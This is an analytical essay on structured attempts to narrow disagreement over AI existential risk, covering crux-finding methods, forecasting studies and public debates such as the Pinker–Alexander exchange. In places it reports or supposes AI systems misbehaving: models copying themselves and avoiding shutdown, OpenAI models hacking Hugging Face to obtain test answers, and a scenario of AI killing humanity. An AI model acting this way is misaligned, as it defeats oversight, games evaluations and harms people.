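By October the two subjects had begun to merge. Hashim and Irwin report that a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a study of AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. The force put Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism dystopian a few weeks earlier, in charge of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents. California had already required incident reports in SB 53.

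## Does structured work on cruxes bring the two sides closer?

In 2023, 22 well-informed people spent eight weeks using a structured method to find out where they really differed about AI risk, with a moderator to keep them civil. This was the fullest attempt so far to see whether the two sides would come closer without the hurry and rudeness common in public debate. By the end they could summarise each other's arguments well, but one group's typical estimate of existential risk was still about 20% and the other's about 0.1%.

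The attempt did help show where the two groups disagreed. Knowing how any one of the proposed test questions would turn out by 2030 would have closed little of the gap between them. They differed more over what AI will do later in the century and over which side has to prove its case.

### Finding a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Suppose a safety researcher wants compulsory tests of AI models because she thinks they may learn to deceive their overseers. If she would drop the demand on seeing proof that they can't, deception is a crux for her. If she would still want the tests because of bioweapons, refuting her on deception will not change her mind about testing.

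Double crux is a method for two people who want to find a question that would move both of them. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit, teaches it in workshops on reasoning. It has four steps:

1. The two people agree on the claim they dispute and make it specific.
2. Each of them separately lists the beliefs behind their position and asks, for each belief, "If I learned this was false, would I change my mind?"
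3. They compare lists and look for a belief that one of them holds, the other rejects, and both positions depend on.
4. They investigate that belief instead of the original claim, and start again if they find a deeper disagreement underneath.

The researcher and her critic might find that both their positions depend on whether existing tests would catch a deceptive model. They could then examine the tests, which is much easier than settling whether AI will kill everyone. But they may have no crux in common. If the critic's real objection is the cost to small companies, nothing they learn about deception will change his mind.

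Adversarial collaboration is more formal. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe it as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly. Before collecting evidence, the two sides then agree, often with a neutral umpire, on what findings would move each of them towards the other.

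Researchers who have tried adversarial collaboration tend to recommend it, but seldom because it converted anyone. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary project, though personal conflicts were usually minor and they thought the results were good. They rarely abandoned their original theories. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

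### How much would a crux change?

Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the participants in 2023 looked for cruxes among forecasting questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For each question they gave a conditional forecast, which is a probability that assumes some other event does or does not happen.

In an invented example, a sceptic and a worried person consider whether an AI model will escape from its developer before 2030, a possible crux of their disagreement.

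| Estimate | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 10% | 40% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, as of now | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if the event happens | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.6% | 10% | About 9 points |

The last row follows from the others, because a person's present estimate has to be the average of their two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think the event is. Let p be the present estimate, c the chance of the event, p₁ the estimate if the event happens and p₀ the estimate if it does not. Then:

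p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀, so p₀ = (p − c × p₁) / (1 − c)

For the sceptic, p₀ is (0.01 − 0.10 × 0.05) / 0.90, or about 0.6%. For the worried person, it is (0.20 − 0.40 × 0.35) / 0.60, or 10%.

If the event happens, both people become more alarmed, but the worried person's estimate rises by 15 points and the sceptic's by four, so the gap grows from 19 points to 30. If it doesn't happen, both become less alarmed and the gap shrinks to about nine points. The sceptic stays close to zero either way, so the gap narrows only if the worried person becomes less worried.

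The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 collaboration, used two scores to rank possible cruxes. The study's authors, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the first one the value of information. It measures how far one person can expect to move on learning the answer. Their worked figures match this formula, with logarithms to base 10:

Value of information = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

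where D(x, y) = x × log(x/y) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

D measures the distance between a new estimate x and an old one y. It gives more weight to changes in small probabilities than plain subtraction would. The institute then compared each score with the highest possible score, which a question would get if its answer revealed whether the catastrophe happens. In the example, the question scores about 9% of that maximum for both people.

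The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how far two people can expect their disagreement to shrink. If q, q₁ and q₀ are the second person's estimates, it is:

Value of discrimination = G(p, q) − [m × G(p₁, q₁) + (1 − m) × G(p₀, q₀)]

where G(x, y) = (x − y) × [log(x/(1 − x)) − log(y/(1 − y))]

G measures the disagreement between two estimates. The two people also disagree about how likely the event is, so m combines their probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds. A negative score means they should expect to disagree more once they know whether it happens.

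In the example, m is about 21%, and the crux would remove about 39% of the disagreement on this scale. In percentage points, the expected gap would fall from 19 to about 13.8, or by 27%. The participants in 2023 found no crux that would remove nearly as much disagreement.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute had already run a larger, less structured exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

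The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Some readers thought the participants were not prepared for the debate. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander asked whether they knew too little about the subject, and quoted Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, who felt he knew as much about AI risk as any subject expert he had dealt with. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

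If he was right, a smaller group with better experts, more time and a single subject should have done better.

### Eight weeks in 2023

The institute ran that study in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts), who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

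These sceptics were unusual among critics because several considered themselves worried about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays on why this century might be unusually important. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

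Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four cruxes.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Range among sceptics | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
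| Range among concerned participants | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group.

Most of the fall from 25% to 20% probably didn't come from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

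Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. When asked afterwards for the other side's best arguments, each group listed much the same ones that the other side had given for itself. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody could yet control an advanced AI's goals.

Most participants also got on. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned group were satisfied and three dissatisfied. So people can still disagree enormously about AI risk after weeks of moderated, mostly friendly discussion, which counts against the idea that rudeness is what keeps the two sides apart. The study can't show whether a ruder discussion would have gone worse, because every participant had the same moderators and rules.

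### The best cruxes closed little of the gap

The strongest shared crux was whether METR or a similar testing group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. This was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the three abilities, Blake would rise only to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, leaving them about 30 points apart. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would be about 19 points. On the institute's scale, they could expect METR's answer to reduce their disagreement by 5.35%.

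The study reports this as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, but that figure seems to come from subtracting 5.35% from the original gap. Averaging the two possible gaps gives 21.7 points, a fall of about one point. Either way, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would leave this pair almost as far apart as before.

The next table shows how the median participant in each group would respond to some of the other questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always average out to the group's overall forecast.

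| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if yes | Concerned: risk if no | Sceptics: risk if yes | Sceptics: risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds the three abilities | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
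| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| The US requires tests of AI systems before release | 21% | 21% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A finding by METR would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold. But that sceptic gave it only a 1% chance of happening, so it added little to the expected convergence. Most of the expected convergence would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if there were no such finding by 2030.

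Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Concerned participants would change their estimates a great deal if prominent safety researchers became less worried, while the median sceptic would not change at all, so that question would push the groups further apart. The sceptics would respond most if other superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects trust in people's reasoning more than a tendency to follow the crowd, since a change of mind by someone with good judgement suggests that there is new evidence.

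As the table's last row shows, learning whether a compulsory testing law existed would not have changed the median forecast in either group. Participants may still have thought testing useful, because a government might pass the law in response to AI becoming more frightening, and that bad news could cancel out the good the law did. The median participant also found it uninformative whether AI becomes a partisan issue or whether the US economy grows by an average of 4% a year. These were ten-minute forecasts, though, and some questions may have been badly worded.

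The cruxes did so poorly partly for a mathematical reason. The estimates a person might hold after learning an answer must average out to their current one, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 1%. No question can therefore seem very informative to someone who is already nearly certain, though a surprising answer could still change the sceptics' estimates a great deal.

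The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would be surprised, and would respond, if AI did something dangerous in the real world, such as killing people in two separate incidents, the second larger than the first. Conservatives in the dial tests seem to have reacted similarly to the Hugging Face attack.

### Where the groups agreed

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

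They also gave similar odds of AI going badly wrong within the next thousand years. The institute asked about a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
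| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not before 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics in this study often expected the danger to come later than the concerned participants did. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the 11 sceptics, three of whom said never.

Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. AI might take over most mental work but still leave people a long tail of important tasks, as happened with self-driving cars. AI would also need robots to control the physical world, and those could take much longer to develop.

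The agreement about the next thousand years is less solid than it looks, because nobody has shown they can forecast accurately that far ahead and the question covers outcomes far milder than extinction. It also has limited use in policy, since a legislator deciding whether to slow AI down this year needs to know whether the danger is 20 years away or 400.

The two sides were also far apart when the question did not require extinction. When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

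However, people who disagree about a probability can still want the same policy. One sceptic thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. If many sceptics agree, the two groups could support the same safety law even if their estimates remain 20 points apart.

### Who has to prove what

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining disagreement is not specifically about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are, given that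 many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

Each group therefore put the burden of proof on the other. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the sceptics' approach "default-success" because they listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while Teshi's group listed what would have to go right for it to survive.

An estimate of extinction risk can depend more on whether someone lists the conditions for extinction or the conditions for survival than on any fact in the list. If extinction requires four separate things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If survival requires four separate things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 41%, so the risk is about 59%. Neither set of assumptions sounds extreme, and two people could reach these figures without noticing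 that they had started with different kinds of lists.

The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants were willing to follow a theoretical argument through several steps. The sceptics thought such arguments usually fail in a complicated world, and preferred to ask how often similar predictions had come true. Discussions could therefore be frustrating. When a concerned participant asked which step of the argument was wrong, sceptics would reply that long-term prediction is hard, and when a sceptic asked exactly how AI would kill everyone, the concerned participants would reply with more theory.

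This is a plausible reading of what participants wrote, but the institute did not test it. Testing it would mean giving the same people a dispute unrelated to AI and seeing whether they divided the same way.

### How much can one small study show?

With only 11 people in each group, the institute could not reliably tell most of the cruxes apart, so their exact ranking is unreliable. The finding that the groups did not converge is much more reliable, because their estimates did not overlap at the start or at the end.

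Selection is a more serious problem. The sceptics had already gone through a four-month tournament in which other people were rewarded for persuading them, and their estimates were still below 1%. The group was therefore unlikely to include anyone whom the arguments for AI risk could easily win over. The concerned participants mostly worked on the subject. This was a sensible way to recruit, because the institute wanted strong disagreement, but the result may not apply to less committed people. At the Harvard talk, the people who knew least about the subject changed their views the most.

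The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, so they earned nothing extra for being right or for changing their minds. It could hardly have paid for accuracy on a question about 2100. The tournament did reward persuasion and accuracy, and its participants didn't converge either, so the form of payment probably doesn't explain the continued disagreement.

Conditional forecasts may also be poor guides to how people will change their estimates. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of how policymakers and the public were responding. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. In the ten-minute version of the question about two deadly AI incidents, the median concerned participant said the incidents would raise their risk estimate to 37%.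 In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

Some of the questions were vague. "Evading" shutdown could mean renting spare servers under several names or breaking into a guarded data centre, which is far harder. James, a sceptic, pointed out that a model could pass the METR test "only barely". A sceptic who pictures a narrow pass and a concerned participant who pictures an unstoppable program will give different conditional forecasts, even if they would react the same way to any actual event.

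The definition of catastrophe was also narrow, covering only extinction or a million-year collapse of the population or the economy. A future in which AI permanently took control but kept people alive and comfortable would not have counted, although many safety researchers fear that outcome. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than extinction.

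*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a deeper objection to single percentages, arguing that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die with stars on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and a single figure hides how little anyone knows. If Blake and Yael had given ranges, theirs might have overlapped.

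Ezra Karger, who helped to run both studies, defended using numbers in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said policymakers already rely on forecasts when they debate AI but rarely state them, so nobody can tell what they are assuming. That is a good reason to ask for numbers, but it is an equally good reason to ask for ranges.

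### Who was right about AI progress?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly.

| What AI achieved by 2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
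|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results seem to favour the concerned side, whose experts had expected faster progress, but they are closely related and so are weaker evidence than four separate tests would be. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

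The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people's forecasts had been and how much existential risk they saw. Trusting the better forecasters therefore can't settle the dispute until at least 2030, when the next large group of questions resolves.

The results weaken one of the sceptics' arguments, which was based on the idea that the world usually changes slowly. A simple rule that assumed no change beat individual forecasters across the 38 questions. The rule works for most things, but it failed for AI. Slow progress is therefore a less safe assumption about AI, though the results don't show whether a very capable system would want to harm anyone.

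### Newer panels

Researchers have since set up larger panels, but to survey experts' views rather than to bring opponents together. The institute launched one in November 2025 and will use it to question the same experts about AI repeatedly. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that the report presented some answers as probabilities when the survey had not asked for probabilities, and the institute changed the wording. Reporting survey answers this way can misstate how much experts disagree.

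In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 international experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the years 2025 to 2030. The study used the Delphi method, which MIT Sloan describes as gathering judgements over several rounds to make agreement and disagreement clearer. The period is too short to test the sceptics' belief that the danger comes later.

In *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, Boeree describes a format more like double crux, in which two opponents had to make the best case for each other's views. It involved one pair and no before-and-after forecasts, so it can't show whether the exercise brings people closer.

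### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the 2023 questions run until 2030, but events have already provided evidence on several of them. The Hugging Face attack showed some of the behaviour that the METR question covers. It does not settle the question, because breaking into one company demonstrates at most part of what a testing body would have to find.

The question about safety researchers looks more likely to end in a no. A yes requires at least three of five named people, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, to halve their estimates of the risk. Christiano and Soares were both still giving public warnings in 2026. If neither has halved his estimate, a yes would require all three of the others to do so. Concerned participants forecast that a no would make them more worried, while most sceptics forecast that it would not change their views.

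The concerned group's median forecast was an 80% chance that the US would make testing compulsory by 2030, and the sceptics' median was 10%. The federal scheme of June 2026 is voluntary in name only, so it might count as compulsory testing on a loose reading, but not on a strict one.

Another question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem would very probably count, so something both groups thought unlikely seems to have happened four years before the deadline. Yet in 2023 the median sceptic expected to still put the risk at about 0.1% if this happened, and the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it did not.

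## What do open letters, debates and joint essays achieve?

The participants in the 2023 collaboration worked in private with a moderator, but most arguments about AI risk happen in public, where each side is also speaking to its own supporters. Four public exchanges between 2023 and 2026 took the form of open letters, a staged debate with an audience vote, a joint essay and a podcast conversation. None offers good evidence that a participant changed a forecast. In three of them, though, people who expected very different futures wanted some of the same policies.

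### Two letters and a long essay

Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended Anthropic's careful wording against Rob Bensinger, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It tells the story of the next few years with two endings. In the darker one, a superintelligent AI covers much of the land with its factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted such stories in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

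Alexander was annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, and on 20 September 2026 he challenged Pinker on X to a public debate with money at stake and an audience vote. He wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should face someone who would push back.

Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), saying he would "delope", a duellist's term for firing into the ground. He called staged debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward "zingers and gotchas" and depend on who is in the audience. He thought any bets should be on checkable predictions. He also apologised for any inadvertent offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity.

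Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that staged debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that had never been his purpose in asking for one. He joked that he had asked only because California law forbids duels, and he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He promised to answer Pinker's four arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards.

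Pinker replied on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay that takes about 52 minutes to read. Its first heading is "Really? Really?", which Alexander had wanted to ask Pinker on stage after each of his own sentences.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker first objected to the idea of superintelligence. He thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to AI and ends in "perfect omniscience". He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that has to learn about the world through observation and experiment rather than by thinking alone.

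Alexander answered that his argument needs only a much simpler claim. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point a model will pass the human level. He accepted that progress will eventually flatten, but saw no compelling reason to expect it to do so just below human ability.

Alexander also defended the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cited studies that found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. He added that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

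The evidence from AI models is weaker than it looks, because Alexander compared different generations of models. Among children aged five to fifteen, the best readers also tend to be the fastest runners because older children do both better, not because reading and running are a single ability. Similarly, newer models are built with more computing power and data, which could improve many separate skills at once. But whether a single quantity explains the improvement hardly matters for predicting what AI will be able to do. If each generation improves at nearly everything, AI systems may eventually beat people at nearly everything.

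Pinker makes a good case against omniscience, but Alexander's argument doesn't depend on it, because an AI could know far less than everything and still outwit the people trying to control it. Pinker's point about experiments is more relevant to how quickly an AI could learn, since a system that has to run trials to learn biology can't master the subject overnight.

Alexander predicted more accurately than Pinker how far language models would improve. Both were in a group that discussed GPT-3 by email in 2022. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, described Pinker as among those more impressed by the model's blunders, and Alexander as more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, for example. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker did not. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI still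 couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but three years later an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

That record doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who took part in the same discussion, was also struck by GPT-3's blunders but said he was terrified of how powerful such systems would become. Someone could equally expect AI to become brilliant without ever threatening anybody. Pinker has long argued that intelligence is different from wanting power, and he returned to the subject in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast episode released four days after his essay.

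Alexander's side replies that training can produce goals the builders never intended. A system might cause trouble without any general desire for power. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how much protection people get from AI's dependence on them. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical letter in Rand's voice, Pinker sees AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as protection, while Alexander expects people to hand AI control of both. *AI 2027* follows Alexander's reasoning, since its AI builds its own factories before it attacks. The protection exists today, but whether it lasts depends on what people let AI run.

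### What does a 25% chance of doom mean?

Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", in a phrase that Robbins quotes. He also pointed out that these figures are higher than the chance a prediction market gave Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

The complaint has some merit. If a forecaster gives hundreds of events a 25% chance and roughly a quarter of them happen, people have reason to trust the forecaster's next 25%. Nobody can build such a record on extinction. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on shorter-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Alexander's range is also wide, because a one-in-three chance (odds of 1 to 2) has twice the odds of a one-in-five chance (1 to 4).

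But Pinker's own comparison puts a number on an event that can happen only once, the 2028 Republican nomination. The market has better evidence than Alexander, such as polls and past primaries, and its traders, unlike him, lose money if they are wrong.

People can bet on extinction too, provided the sceptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, $100. Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If p is the chance of extinction before the repayment date, and interest is left aside, someone who receives $100 breaks even by promising to repay:

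R = 100 / (1 − p)

R is $100.10 at 0.1%, about $133 at 25%, and $200 at 50%. A person who says 25% but refuses to promise even $110 may not believe the estimate, or may just dislike debt. So the estimate has a meaning, although it is hard to show that it is right. Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence against an estimate of 25%, because that estimate gave survival a 75% chance.

Pinker was less fair about dates. Right after giving Alexander's odds, he noted that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, and that it was about six weeks away. But the most likely single year can still be improbable, since a forecast spread over 20 years might give the top year only 10%. Pinker did mention that the median forecasts were later. However, the passage he quoted at the start of his essay dates the killing to mid-2030, so even the scenario he was criticising did not place extinction in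 2027.

### Ideas and people

The dispute over conduct began on 20 September, when Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or "boosting" others who said, that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, are untrustworthy because of their "unconventional lifestyles", are insensitive to those who worry about nearer harms, and are paranoid and deserve to be laughed out of the room.

Pinker said he was puzzled. He wrote that he had never criticised Alexander or disagreed with him in public, let alone called him names. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

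Both statements could be accurate, because Alexander complained about things Pinker had said or shared about "us", while Pinker denied having attacked "you". Alexander also grouped writing an insult with sharing an article that contains one, although writing one is worse.

A paragraph Pinker wrote in 2023 shows that his distinction doesn't quite fit his own record. It comes from an email exchange that Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, and Marginal Revolution reprinted it in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. Most of the paragraph criticizes the reasoning of people worried about AI, who Pinker says start from a few assumptions and add one doubtful step after another until they are far beyond anything plausible. That is a fair criticism of an argument, and the superforecasters in the 2023 collaboration made much the same one.

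Pinker then attributes the error to the kind of people who make it. He calls it an "occupational hazard" of belonging to a community "that distinguishes itself by raw brainpower", and says parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements have "jumped the shark". Alexander is a prominent member of both. Pinker doesn't name him or mention his lifestyle or sex in the paragraph, so it supports only part of Alexander's complaint. But a reader who belongs to those movements could reasonably take it personally.

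Alexander's letter is less civil than Pinker's. Pinker makes a small dig by saying he shares Alexander's commitment to rationality and effective altruism "at least in their original, lower-case versions". Alexander says he would have enjoyed watching Pinker "squirm", and his charge of dishonour is about Pinker's character.

It also sits oddly with advice Alexander gave in 2019. In a passage quoted on the page *Steven Pinker*, he made fun of people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker over AI. He told them to treat Pinker as a "black box" that produces arguments, keeping the good ones and quickly rejecting the bad ones. By that standard, Pinker's honour was never worth arguing about. Alexander could answer that in 2026 Pinker's posts were influencing a public argument about laws, so a careless post did more harm.

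Each man conceded something. Alexander stopped defending debates as a way to find the truth. Pinker apologised for unintended offence without admitting he had done anything wrong, and the standfirst of his letter describes the dangers of AI as real.

### Did the anger help?

The challenge produced two letters and a long essay in nine weeks, and Alexander says he received many offers to host from podcasters and debating societies. His irritation also seems to have led him to revisit Pinker's old predictions. They are the most useful evidence in the exchange, and he might have left them out of a more polite letter.

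However, Pinker had argued with Aaronson at length in 2022 without anyone challenging him to a duel, so anger may not have been necessary to get an answer. The quarrel over honour also took up space with who had shared which insult, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Alexander limited the damage by addressing the arguments about AI first and keeping the quarrel separate.

Robbins thinks the tone hid the substance. Speaking as Ayn Rand, Robbins tells the two writers that the public can see that one is frightened and the other calm, but can't tell what they disagree about. This is a guess, since nobody has surveyed their readers, but a plausible one for people who saw only the posts on X.

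Robbins also notes that the two agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and that neither wants to ban it. According to Robbins, they disagree only about the nature of AI.

That is broadly right, but it overstates the agreement. Pinker and Alexander both think governments should do something, but they disagree a good deal about how much. "Dangerous" can refer to fraud or to extinction. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power, a much more drastic kind of regulation. Robbins reports later in the same letter that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which research on controlling AI succeeds and one in which the world permanently bans minds smarter than ours. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander also supports campaigning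 for a global pause.

### A vote in Toronto

Pinker told Alexander that he had taken part in only one formal debate of this kind, where Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. It was one of the Munk Debates, a long-running series in Toronto that held a debate on AI in June 2023.

Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. The speakers made timed statements and rebuttals and took part in a moderated discussion. The audience had chosen to attend a debate on this subject. They voted before and after it, and the side that gained votes won.

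Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, and opposition rose from 33% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won because of this shift, although nearly two-thirds of the final vote still went against them.

This scoring favours whichever side starts with fewer supporters, because it has more people to win over. The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. A net shift of three points could mean that three voters in a hundred switched sides, or that 20 switched one way and 17 the other.

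The motion also didn't say how likely a disaster must be to count as a threat. Someone who put the chance at 1% could vote for the motion because 1% seemed far too high, or against it because 1% seemed low. They might have changed their vote without changing their estimate.

The audience's average estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, but concern fell slightly in Toronto, where people heard committed speakers on both sides. The audiences and questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the results are consistent with the idea that a warning may persuade people less when an able opponent answers it.

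The motion was only about the threat, so the vote can't show whether the two halves of the audience wanted the same laws. Organisers of a staged debate need a motion that divides people, so they have little reason to look for anything the speakers agree on.

### A joint essay by rival forecasters

In the month *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and companies take a long time to adopt new tools. Many readers treated the two works as opposites. In November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a joint essay by contributors to both, including Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*.

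They wrote for people who already followed AI closely. Nobody voted or picked a winner. The main constraint was that people on both sides had to be willing to sign the text. Their points of agreement included these:

- AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning roughly a system that matches people at all mental work. If strong AGI arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology.
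- Models will soon do very well on most existing benchmarks, but may still fail at everyday tasks.
- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. AI should therefore not control critical systems or make important decisions.
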